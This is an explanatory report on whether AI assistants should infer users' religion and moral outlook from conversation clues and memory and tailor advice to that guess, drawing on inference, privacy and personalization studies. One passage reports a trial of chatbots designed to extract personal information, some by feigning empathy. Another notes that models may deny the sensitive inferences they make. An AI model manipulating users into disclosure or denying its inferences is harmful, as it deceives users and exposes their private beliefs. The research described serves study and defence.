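# Should AI assistants infer users' religious and moral commitments to tailor advice?

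## How an assistant comes to hold a view of a user's beliefs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use assistants for recipes and computer code, and also for advice on marriage, money, illness and family duty, where a good answer may depend on what the person asking holds sacred or right. In this report, a person's "worldview" means their religious and moral commitments, including secular and philosophical ones such as humanism.

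An assistant can often guess at a user's worldview from what the user writes, then tailor its advice to that guess without telling the user. Whether it should is a question for moral philosophy, privacy law and the companies that build these products. The answer depends largely on whether the belief is stated, meaning the user has told the assistant about it, or inferred, meaning the assistant attributes it to the user from indirect clues.

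### Four routes into an answer

A language model writes each answer from a single text that contains the developer's standing instructions, any notes the product has kept about the user, and the conversation so far, including the newest message. It processes this text using associations it learned in training.

An assistant learns a user's beliefs most directly when the user states them. When someone writes that she is a practising Quaker and asks whether to take a job with an arms manufacturer, she makes it fairly clear that she wants the assistant to weigh her faith.

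Often the current message only implies a belief. A user who asks for help telling his imam that he will miss Friday prayers strongly implies that he is Muslim. A request for a wedding toast that works without alcohol reveals much less, since the couple might be Muslim, Mormon or Methodist, or might be avoiding alcohol because of pregnancy or recovery from addiction. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for predicting a personal characteristic that a text does not state. How well models do this is a separate empirical question.

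An assistant may also draw on memory, the information it keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. A remark the user made while planning a dinner can then affect an answer about a divorce. Memory can also become outdated. A user who mentioned in January that they go to Mass may have left the Church by June, and an assistant that relies on the January remark would be assuming a belief the user no longer holds.

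Finally, the model may have only a name, a place or a language to go on, and may assume the religion that appears most often with it in the training text. It may assume that a user called Mohammed is Muslim, that one writing from Salt Lake City is Mormon, or that one writing in Arabic is Muslim, though Arabic is the mother tongue of millions of Christians. Guesses of this kind are common in statistics. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of usage figures, estimates how many people with typically masculine or feminine first names use ChatGPT, because the company does not collect users' gender, and it leaves out names that fit neither group. A wrong guess about one person barely changes that total, but in a conversation the whole effect of the mistake falls on one user. There is more room for such mistakes as more kinds of people use these products, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption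 has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse.

A model can also use religious language without having guessed anything about the user's beliefs, so an answer that ignores the user's worldview may still express another. In *A Humanist Warning to OpenAI*, a post on the company's community forum, a secular user complains that responses to requests for emotional support included words like "blessed" and "sacred" even when the prompt was purely psychological. This is one person's account and doesn't show how common the problem is.

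### Inferring, storing and acting

People who worry about an assistant "knowing" their religion may mean that it infers their beliefs, stores them, or acts on them. Suppose a user asks for a kosher caterer for a nephew's bar mitzvah. The model infers a belief if it treats the user as probably Jewish for the rest of that conversation. The product stores a belief if it saves a note that the user keeps kosher. The assistant acts on a belief if the user asks a month later for a hotel in Lisbon and it favours one within walking distance of a synagogue.

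An assistant can infer a user's beliefs, store information about them, or act on them, and each can happen without the others. A model can infer a belief without keeping the inference after the chat ends. A product can store only the fact that a user once asked about kosher caterers, and a later model may infer the user's religion from it. An assistant that acts on a stated belief may have inferred nothing. Stored information is also easier to see than an inference. A user may be able to open a list of saved notes and delete an entry, but an inference usually leaves no such record, because the word "kosher" can change a model's output without the model writing "this user is Jewish" anywhere.

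An assistant can act on its view of a user's beliefs by changing the framing or the substance of its advice. Framing is the wording, examples and tone. Substance is what the advice recommends and which considerations it includes. For example, a user might ask how to deal with a brother who stole from her. If the assistant thinks she is Christian, it might mention the parable of the prodigal son. If it thinks she is secular, it might describe how a family therapist would approach the first conversation. Only the framing differs if the assistant would make the same suggestion either way, such as meeting the brother once he has agreed to repay the money, and give the same reasons for and against it. The substance differs if it would urge her to forgive the debt when it thinks she is Christian but to call a lawyer when it thinks she is secular.

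Tone and substance are not always this easy to separate. An assistant that drops the lawyer from the Christian's list of options has changed the substance of its advice, even if the rest of the list is neutral in tone. Omissions like this are especially hard for users to notice.

### The fasting month and the care home

One case involves most of these distinctions. A user asks an assistant for a month of meal plans with nothing to eat or drink between dawn and sunset. Some months later, the user writes that looking after their ailing father at home is becoming too much, and asks whether to move him into a care home. The user has never mentioned a religion, but the assistant has the meal plans in its memory.

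The meal plans suggest that the user is observing Ramadan, the month in which Muslims who are able to do so fast during daylight, but the user may instead cook for a Muslim spouse, work as a dietitian, or be keeping a friend company in the fast. To tailor its advice, the assistant must also infer from the user's being Muslim how they think about ageing parents. Islamic teaching gives great weight to the care of parents, but Muslim families disagree about whether a good care home can satisfy that duty, and plenty of people with no religion feel the same obligation just as strongly.

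The assistant could respond in at least five ways:

- It could ignore the clue and answer as it would answer anyone, going through the father's medical needs and wishes, the cost, and the strain on the user.
- It could ask whether there are religious, cultural or family commitments that the user wants it to consider, and advise after hearing the reply.
- It could lay out how several traditions, secular ones among them, think about what adult children owe their parents, and leave the user to pick out what applies.
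- It could tailor openly. The assistant would mention the meal plans, explain that it took them as a sign that the user may be Muslim, and give advice on that footing while inviting correction.
- It could tailor silently, giving advice shaped by the same guess with no mention of the guess. It might, for instance, recommend paid help at home and put the care home last.

An assistant that silently tailors its advice might change only the framing, for example by speaking of honouring one's father while giving the advice it would give anybody, or it might change the recommendation itself. Either way, the user sees only the finished advice and cannot tell whether the assistant put home help first because of the father's condition or because of a request for recipes.

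### How often people bring religion to an assistant

*ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (The Christian Post, 2026) reports on an analysis published in autumn 2026, in which OpenAI counted about 70 million requests a week about religion. From September 2025 to September 2026, about 45% of these concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Some 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages on Christianity dealt with Bible passages.

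Seventy million requests about religion a week would be about 0.4% of ChatGPT's messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that by the middle of 2025 people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which comes to 17.5 billion a week. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different periods and one request may take several messages. A count of requests about religion would probably also miss the cases that matter most here. These include the care-home question, which contains no religious word, and most questions about divorce, inheritance, drinking or end-of-life treatment in which a user's worldview affects the answer.

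The figures also don't show what the people asking believe. OpenAI reads them as evidence of devotion. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* (2026) quotes the company's description of people using AI to "deepen their understanding of their faith, not to replace it". This assumes that people who ask about a faith hold it, but Christian Today points out that some could be learning about other people's religions. The seasonal pattern lends OpenAI's reading some support. The Christian Post reports that requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity around Easter, as one would expect if the users were observant. But schoolteachers, journalists and people invited to a neighbour's feast also have more reason to ask at those times. Some believers also ask as part of their job. OpenAI's *How pastor Ben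 Palka uses ChatGPT* (2026) profiles a minister in Washington, D.C., who uses the assistant to prepare sermons. If he asked how a passage might strike a young congregation, an assistant could infer little about what he himself needs to hear.

The meaning of OpenAI's figures on religious requests also depends on how the company counted them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains that, in an earlier study, automated tools sorted the messages and researchers did not read them. If OpenAI counted religious requests the same way, the label "Islam" describes only the topic of a message. The five religions with published shares add up to 86%, which leaves about 14% for everything else. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks on behalf of readers of a Pagan news site how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about practices like theirs.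 An assistant trying to guess one user's beliefs would face the same difficulty. A question about Ramadan is clearly about Islam, but a question about the winter solstice could come from a Pagan or a gardener.

### Who asks a chatbot for moral advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that religious Americans tended to be open to taking moral questions to machines. This may seem surprising, because the Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in the place of God, and when the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, a backlash led it to remove the character's clerical title within two days. The psychologists ran two studies, in March and September 2025, with 348 and 347 participants from Prolific, an online panel. They preregistered both studies, putting their hypotheses on record in advance, and balanced the samples by sex, age,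 ethnicity and political affiliation.

Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They used the same scale to report how often they prayed and attended services, and they also rated how religious they were. Zheng and colleagues averaged the prayer and attendance answers into a score for religious behaviour. This score correlated with seeking moral advice from chatbots at 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-rated religiosity had weaker correlations, at 0.21 and 0.27. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious behaviour was still associated with about 0.3 of a point more advice-seeking. The link was similar in both studies but modest, with religious behaviour accounting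 for roughly a tenth of the variation in how often people sought advice.

Zheng and colleagues tested which other traits might explain the link between religious practice and consulting a chatbot. The strongest was a general habit of seeking moral advice. Participants who prayed and worshipped more also turned more often to 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI. In a model that tested several explanations at once, this habit accounted for about 70% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. The view that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters accounted for a smaller part. Open-mindedness about moral issues explained nothing further once these two were in the model, and in the second study neither did deference to authority or a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike. The researchers conclude that religious life trains people to consult widely, and that they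 use chatbots in addition to their other advisers, not in place of them.

The habit explanation is plausible, but the questions about the 13 other sources used the same frequency scale as the question about chatbots. Participants who tend to pick high numbers would therefore create part of the link even if habit played no role. The evidence for the authority explanation is weaker. In the second study, the association between religious behaviour and seeing chatbots as moral authorities was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, politics and other factors. Both studies also measured each participant only once, so they cannot show what causes what, as the researchers acknowledge.

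More than half of the participants were Christian and only four in each study were Muslim, whereas OpenAI's figures show that nearly half of the religious requests ChatGPT receives are about Islam. The results therefore provide very little evidence about the user in the care-home case, even if that user is Muslim. They do make it hard to assume that devout people avoid asking assistants moral questions. Zheng and colleagues did not ask whether these users want advice from within their own tradition. Someone who already consults a pastor, a sister and two old friends may go to the chatbot for an outside view.

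## What models can infer about religion and morality from text

An assistant needs some idea of what users believe to give them advice from within their own tradition or an outside view. When a user hasn't stated a belief, the assistant has to infer it. Researchers have measured in detail how well language models infer age, income and home town, but they have done much less work on religion and moral outlook. Part of the case about religion therefore rests on results for other attributes.

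### The ETH Zurich experiment

Research on inference by modern language models largely starts with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an ETH Zurich study that tested whether an off-the-shelf model could profile strangers from what they had written online. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

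The researchers sampled 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts. They looked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. They did not look for religion or moral outlook.

The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the Reddit profiles and labeling what they could infer about each person, without asking the users for the right answers. They scored each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum a comment came from, which the models could not, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. Of 1,184 labels, they kept the 1,066 about which they were at least "quite certain".

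Every model received the same prompt, with one person's comments between a fixed opening and a fixed closing. The model had to infer all the attributes, explain its reasoning and give its three best guesses for each attribute, in order. The prompt included the possible values for attributes that had a set list, such as income bands. GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

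| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Larger models did better, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so a current model would probably score higher on the same comments.

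The scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, so a mistake the model shared with the researchers counted as a success. They also cover only attributes for which a human reader had found a clue. If a profile revealed nothing about income, it had no income label, and a baseless guess about that person's income did not lower the model's score. An equivalent test for religion would not penalize a model for attributing a faith to someone who has given no real sign of one, which is one of the most important errors an assistant can make.

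Staab and colleagues also tested whether anonymising the comments would protect the writers. A commercial tool from Microsoft blanked out the places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers that it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes tested, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the labels that humans had found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The tool removed direct mentions but left slang, habits and context that the model could still use. Likewise, a tool that deleted the word "mosque" would leave in a question about what to eat before dawn, from which a model might infer that the user is fasting for Ramadan.

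### Likes, contacts and calendars

In the best-known early prediction of religion, from 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted Facebook users' religion and other characteristics from their "likes", without needing them to write anything. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they started with a table of 55,000 likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked an item. They used singular value decomposition, which summarises a large table by its main patterns, to reduce the likes to 100 components, and made their predictions from those. With this method, a like can count as evidence of religion even if the item has no religious content, as long as people of one faith like it more often than others do.

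Other researchers soon studied text closer to what people type into an assistant. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey of the field, describes work that used models trained on Facebook likes to predict religion, age, gender and political views from search queries. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review from 2018, however, places religion among the attributes with only a limited literature.

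For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that 465 adults in the United States installed on their own phones. The app collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. Language models used this material to guess sensitive facts about the participants, and a further step selected the guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Each participant then rated the accuracy of five guesses.

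The model made 104 guesses about religion, or 4.5% of the total. It saw several Unitarian Universalist events in one participant's calendar and inferred that the participant or someone close to them was involved in that community. It inferred that another participant had a connection to the Jewish community because their contacts included a Jewish federation and names that it took to be Jewish. It concluded that a third belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members live in the area. Participants rated all three guesses as accurate, but the third was lucky, since the same reasoning would assign that religion to everyone living nearby. The calendar was better evidence because it showed what someone had planned to do.

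Radway and colleagues don't report accuracy for religion separately. Across all topics, participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Guesses that drew on calendars or reminders were accurate 59.3% of the time, and those that drew on contacts 53.9%. The study used open models with tight limits on data and computing time, so a large company could probably do better.

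The participants' explanations of the errors are more useful for thinking about religion than the averages. In 18.7% of the errors, the model had the timing wrong, as when a participant was no longer involved in something. In 11.9%, the guess was true of someone else, such as a husband or daughter. Another 4.9% came from assuming that a person resembled their community. An assistant could easily make the same mistakes about someone who has stopped going to church, someone married to a Muslim, or an atheist in a devout town.

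Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. This gives some support to tailoring based on good evidence. But the participants had agreed to let an app search their phones, and they saw each guess and the reasoning behind it, which users don't see when an assistant tailors its advice silently. When accurate guesses made participants uncomfortable, it was mostly because the subject was private.

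A benchmark called LUCid tests whether models can infer a user's religion from chat histories, but none of the other evidence here directly measures what models can infer from conversations with an assistant. Such inference doesn't seem to require an advanced system. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that fairly simple models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. It suggests that large language models may learn similar associations in training without anyone intending it, and may output a denial when a user asks about them.

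### Moral outlook

Psychologists often describe moral outlook using Moral Foundations Theory, which distinguishes concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A questionnaire is used to score people on each concern. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who also answered the questionnaire, which makes it possible to test whether their writing reveals their scores. The task is to classify each person as high or low on each of the five concerns, based on everything they posted.

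People rarely use openly moral words such as "harmful" or "compassionate" in everyday conversation, but their other words can also be evidence of their moral concerns. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes earlier research in which methods that used all of a person's words predicted these concerns significantly better than methods that used only the moral ones. An assistant might therefore infer something about a user's moral outlook from months of messages about gardening and household bills, even if the user avoids moral subjects.

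Other research measures the moral content of a message, which is an easier task and less relevant to advice. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tests language models on texts that people have labelled by moral foundation. One example, "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation", is labelled "authority". A model could label that sentence correctly and still be wrong about the user, who might be quoting her father to complain about him.

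Even accurate scores would be a poor guide to what someone should do. A traditional Catholic, a Confucian and a career soldier might all score high on authority and still disagree about whether to move a father into a care home. The five scores also don't record specific commitments, such as pacifism or a promise never to put a parent in an institution, which often decide moral questions.

### When a 90% accurate guess is usually wrong

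An accuracy figure for religion would still not show how far to trust a particular guess, because that also depends on how common the religion is. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users hold a certain faith, and that a classifier is right 90% of the time for members and non-members alike. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged as members | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 | 20 | 200 |
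| Non-members | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 1,160 people, of whom only 180, or about 16%, are members of the faith. It finds nearly all the members, but there are so many more non-members that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are members. If 30% of users held the faith, the same classifier would be right about 79% of the people it flagged.

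For a small religion, a classifier must wrongly flag very few non-members if most of the people it flags are to be members. Suppose 2% of people belong to a religion and the classifier identifies 90% of them. For at least half of the people it flags to be members, it can wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of non-members. For nine in ten to be members, it can wrongly flag no more than about 0.2%.

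A system can also avoid false alarms by nearly always guessing a common religion or none. A classifier that never flagged anyone as a member of a faith held by 2% of users would be right about 98% of users but would miss every member. Some models lean in this direction. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that all four models tended to make people Christian or unaffiliated when required to assign a religion, and that they associated older generations with Christianity and younger ones with no affiliation.

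The example assumes the assistant has only one clue, but more evidence can change the result a great deal. Members in the example are nine times as likely as non-members to be flagged, so a flag raises the chance of membership from 2% to 16%. A second clue of the same strength would raise it to about 62%, and a third to about 94%. A single clue can also be much stronger, as when a user mentions preparing for her own baptism next month, which leaves little doubt about her religion.

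But clues add up in this way only if they are independent, and they often share a cause. The user in the care-home case might have asked for a recipe to break the fast and the date of Eid as well as the meal plans. Someone who cooks for a Muslim spouse would be just as likely to make all three requests as a Muslim user. The second and third requests would therefore add very little evidence, and an assistant that counted them separately would become overconfident.

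A classifier can also have high average accuracy while often failing to recognise converts. Suppose that a tenth of the faith's members are converts, and that the classifier recognises 95% of those raised in the faith but only 45% of converts, whose names, families and home towns suggest a different background. It would still recognise 90% of members overall while missing more than half of the converts. It might also assign many of them to the religion they had left.

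People who have left the faith have the opposite problem. A classifier may mistake them for members because they may still know the faith's vocabulary, keep its holidays with their parents and live among its members. Suppose that 100 of the 9,800 non-members once belonged, and that the classifier flags 60 of them. It could still be right about 90% of non-members overall, but its false alarm rate would be 60% for former members and less than 10% for other non-members. The mistake may also hurt former members more. Someone who left a strict church after a divorce may be distressed to receive marriage advice in that church's language, and may wonder how the assistant knew about their past.

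### From one remark to a lasting record

To check a guess with the user, an assistant would need to identify the remarks the guess came from. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiling system that keeps track of this. The system reads a person's posts one at a time and builds a network of the people, places, habits and circumstances they mention, linking each item to the post it came from. When it infers an attribute, it cites the parts of the network it used, so the inference can be traced to the original posts.

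The system was right 86.7% of the time on artificial profiles labelled with the same eight attributes as in the ETH Zurich study, compared with 88.7% when the researchers gave the posts directly to a model. They tested only age and sex on 208 real Reddit users, and the system was right about age 80.8% of the time and about sex 88.5% of the time. Neither test included religion. A typical guess about a real user traced back to about 3% of that person's posts.

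Khan and colleagues then deleted the cited posts and ran the system again. In a sample of real-user cases where it had originally been right every time, it was still right in 73.3%, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. The cited posts mattered, but other posts often contained enough evidence to support the same inference. A user in the care-home case who deleted the meal plans from the assistant's memory might therefore not remove the inference if, for example, an old question about prayer times in Lisbon was still there.

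Memory can also change what users say. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 80 sessions between an assistant and each of 300 artificial users. A language model played each user, using 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. The attributes did not include religion. The system wrote a summary after every session, but the assistant could read earlier summaries only in some runs. Any difference between the final records therefore came from the conversations.

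Assistants with memory gave better answers, especially when following up on earlier sessions. By the later sessions, a model could also correctly infer more of the user's attributes from these assistants' records. Users' opening messages revealed an attribute about equally often with and without memory, but after the assistant had replied, 18.5% of user messages revealed one with memory, compared with 12.1% without. The assistant would mention or assume something from an earlier session, the user would confirm it or let it pass, and the next summary would record it again.

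Wrong guesses could persist in the same way. Users often didn't correct them, and the system recorded them and later repeated them. Refusing to discuss an attribute didn't reliably help either. When simulated users had instructions not to reveal their attributes, a refusal pushed the model's next guess towards the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance.

The same could easily happen with religion. If the assistant wrote, "Since you'll be fasting again this spring", a dietitian who had asked for the meal plans for a client might ignore the remark and get on with her question. In the record, her failure to correct it would then look like confirmation. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, but Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people. For all eight, the assistant's record revealed more attributes when memory was on.

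A chatbot can also ask users for personal information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot combined one of three open models with one of four sets of instructions: one neutral set and three for collecting personal information, either by asking directly, by first giving the user something useful, or by offering empathy and support.

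All three approaches drew out significantly more personal information than the neutral chatbots did. The chatbots that asked directly or offered something useful collected the most, but participants found them riskier. The empathetic chatbots collected less, but participants trusted them as much as they trusted the neutral ones. The trial used chatbots built to extract information, so it doesn't show what ordinary assistants do. But it suggests that users can't count on feeling uneasy when they are revealing a lot.

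### Defences and their cost

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results among recent defences against attribute inference. Their method finds the words that contribute most to an inference and rewrites those passages. It also adds a string of text that makes a model refuse requests to infer personal attributes. Together, these steps cut accuracy on several open models from around 50% to below 5%.

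The second part needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not use it on closed models such as GPT-4o. On those models, rewriting alone reduced accuracy from 71% to 27% on one set of artificial comments and from 71% to 34% on another. An automated judge scored the rewritten comments on meaning, readability and invented content, giving them about 87 out of 100 when a strong model did the rewriting and about 81 when a weaker one did.

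Some attributes were much easier to hide than others. In a test with one of the Llama models, rewriting reduced accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on income only from 51% to 41%. Income had just a few possible values, so a model could often guess correctly with little evidence. Yan and colleagues didn't test religion, but by the same logic, it might be easier to hide which small faith a user belongs to than whether the user is religious at all.

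Other researchers are trying to protect privacy while losing less of a text's meaning. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite text, attack the result and judge how much meaning has survived. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines defences meant to stop a provider from identifying its users, and finds that every defence that changed users' messages made their conversations with the assistant less useful. Published tests may also make rewriting look safer than it is, since *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that they had used only attackers without web search.

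These defences suit people posting in public better than people asking for advice. A Reddit user can rewrite a comment about commuting without losing much, but a user who wants help telling his imam that he will miss Friday prayers can't remove the evidence of his religion without removing the question. The added string of text would not help him much either, because it works when someone asks a model to name a personal attribute, and an assistant can guess a user's religion and act on the guess without being asked to.

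Kaneko and colleagues had more success by changing the assistant's replies. They told it not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user had raised them. The records then revealed about as much as they did when the assistant had no memory, while the answers stayed just as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier sessions. For religious tailoring, however, this instruction could make wrong guesses harder to correct. In the care-home case, it would stop the assistant from asking whether the user is Muslim. A wrong guess could still affect the advice, because the assistant could put paid help at home first without mentioning religion.

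## Two studies of religious tailoring, one that rewards it and one that counts it as bias

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should change its advice to fit a user's religion. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives models credit for answers that suit traits the user never stated, including religion. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026) counts religious language in financial advice as bias, even when the client belongs to that religion.

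### Toppings for nachos

One example query in LUCid asks for good nacho toppings. Pulled pork would suit many people, but not a Muslim who avoids pork. If the user once mentioned fasting for Ramadan while asking about train times, Okite and colleagues want the assistant to use that remark. Researchers call this implicit personalization, meaning tailoring to a trait the user hasn't stated.

Most memory systems would miss the remark because they search by similarity. They convert the query and each earlier conversation into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then retrieve the conversations whose numbers are closest to the query's. A question about nachos therefore brings back chats about snacks. Okite and colleagues argue that a system should instead retrieve whatever helps with the user's task, even from a conversation on another subject.

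The benchmark has 1,936 queries. The right answer to each depends on one of six traits: the user's field of work or study, age group, location, religion, health or preferred style of communication. The published percentages imply that the answer depends on religion in only 91 queries.

The researchers built each user's history from two pools of conversations. Conversations in the first pool hint at a trait without stating it. Some came from public collections of chatbot conversations, and a language model wrote others. For religion, the researchers inserted cues, such as a reference to Ramadan, into ordinary conversations. The second pool holds about 700 conversations that reveal nothing about the user, which the researchers picked by hand from more than 10,000. For a religion query, they hid the hinting conversation least similar to the query among the impersonal conversations most similar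 to it. The finished histories contain 30 to 500 conversations.

This design makes similarity to the query a poor way to find the conversation a model needs. In three earlier benchmarks, between 91% and 99% of the time, the needed conversation was more similar to the query than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. In LUCid the figure is 51%, about chance, and it drops to 22% in the hard subset, the 895 queries about age, location and religion.

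Retrieval almost always failed on the hard subset. When a standard system picked ten conversations from a history of 200, it included the right one 0.8% of the time, compared with 5% for random choice. The best system managed 8%. In another test, a model had to choose ten conversations out of 30. Explicit instructions to look for personal facts on unrelated topics raised its success rate from 13% to 35%, about the same as random choice.

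These figures are better evidence about similarity search than about what assistants know of their users. Someone who keeps a religious diet has probably asked about food before, and a search for "nachos" could easily find an old question about halal gelatine. LUCid deliberately removes such easy clues. Okite and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic test, not a full measure of how personalization works in real use.

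They also tested whether models could use the clue without a retrieval system. Four models answered the queries with different amounts of information about the user:

| What the model received | All queries, range across models | Religion queries, average |
|---|---|---|
| The query alone | 43–47% | 25% |
| The query and a history of 50 conversations | 49–57% | Not reported |
| The query and only the conversation or conversations with the clue | 70–80% | 55% |
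| The query and the trait itself | 94–96% | Nearly 100% |

With the full history, the models did only slightly better than with no history. Adding more conversations lowered their accuracy. One model, Qwen, was right 74% of the time when it received only the material with the clue, 60% with five conversations and 48% with 200.

Religion was the hardest trait to pick up from a hint. Given only the conversation containing the clue, Qwen gave a suitable answer to 42% of the religion queries and Gemini to 66%. The models almost never failed once they were told the user's religion, so they clearly had the knowledge they needed but had trouble inferring the religion or applying what they inferred. All four were lighter models that stronger ones have since overtaken, so the best current assistants probably miss fewer hints.

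### The "likely" believer

A language model judges the answers. For religion queries, it receives the question, the answer and the user's religion. It must decide whether the content fits the "likely norms, values, and sensitivities of a person of this religion", ignoring whether the answer mentions religion. Its instructions list matters to check where relevant, including food, alcohol, modesty, sexuality, worship, holidays, family roles and moral conduct. An answer fails if it meaningfully conflicts with those norms.

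An answer can therefore pass without tailoring. A list of beans, cheese and jalapeños suits a Muslim user even if the model has no information about the user's religion. This is probably why models gave suitable answers to a quarter of the religion queries without any information about the user. A model could raise its score on food questions by leaving out pork and alcohol for everyone.

Okite and colleagues give one example of success and one of failure. In the first, a user who mentioned in an earlier conversation that her children were practising surahs (chapters of the Quran) asks for comfortable clothing for exercising outdoors with her girlfriends in hot weather. Gemini suggests loose, long-sleeved clothing and adds cooling sports hijabs in case she wears a hijab. In the second, a user who once mentioned a neighbourhood mosque asks for interesting tacos, and Gemini's suggestions include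 avocado in beer batter.

The taco example works because the dietary rule is clear and widely known, but the judge's standard depends on the assumption that one answer suits the likely members of a religion, which is weak even for nachos. Eating beef and cheese together breaks Jewish dietary law, but many Jews don't follow it. Some Hindus are vegetarian, while others avoid only beef. Some Muslims will eat any chicken, and others want to know how the animal was slaughtered.

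For food, this variety often does little harm, because an answer that suits the strictest believer usually suits the rest as well. A Muslim who eats pepperoni loses little if an assistant suggests only chicken and beans. The variety matters more for family roles. Suppose a Muslim woman asks how she and her husband should divide childcare when both of them work. Advice that assumes she wants a traditional marriage, or an equal one, would fail her if the assumption is wrong. The judge has to treat one of these as the likely norm, so it would mark down advice that suits the many believers who live differently.

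The checks on the judge show that it applies its standard consistently. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 100 answers, and three different language models agreed on 96% of verdicts. But the checks don't show whether an answer suited the user, because the users are fictional and couldn't be asked.

LUCid also has no misleading hints. The conversations around the clue reveal nothing personal, so no history includes, for example, a dietitian asking for a meal plan for a Muslim client. A model that took any mention of a mosque to mean the user is Muslim would lose no points, although most such guesses can be wrong for a small religion.

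The case for using unstated traits is stronger than these problems might suggest. Okite and colleagues argue that generic answers can be unsafe as well as unhelpful. In one of their examples, a user with an old knee injury asks for a beginner's yoga routine, and the model recommends poses that put weight on the knee. In others, a teenager asks for help getting alcohol. An assistant that ignored what it had learned about these users could harm them.

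They also show that an answer given without information about the user isn't necessarily neutral. When models weren't told where a user lived, they mostly answered as if the user were in the United States or another Western country, and didn't mention the assumption. Similarly, a model that suggests a recipe with beer in the batter treats the user as someone who drinks, even though it hasn't made any decision about the user's faith. Okite and colleagues recommend that when context is missing, models state the uncertainty or offer answers for different kinds of user. Either would also help when the context is ambiguous, as a single remark about a mosque often is.

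### When memory intrudes

A model that mentioned a user's religion in every answer could still do well on LUCid, because the judge checks only for conflicts with religious norms. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of overuse of personal details. Its 1,700 test items, built from the conversation histories of 20 people, check whether an assistant brings up personal details that are irrelevant to the question, repeats the same details across answers, or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

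Every memory system Hu and colleagues tested made models worse by this measure, with overall scores 26% to 61% lower than the same models scored without memory. On questions unrelated to a user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100% without memory and between 38% and 78% with it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a model without memory has no stored details to bring up. Still, they found that the systems retrieved old material even when none of it was relevant, and that the models gave this material more than twice as much weight as the question itself, which is a plausible cause of the lower scores.

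They don't report separate results for religion. But their findings are consistent with LUCid's, because both groups tested systems that search by similarity. Such a system may overlook a user's remark about Ramadan when she asks for nacho toppings, then bring up her fasting when she asks about the history of bread.

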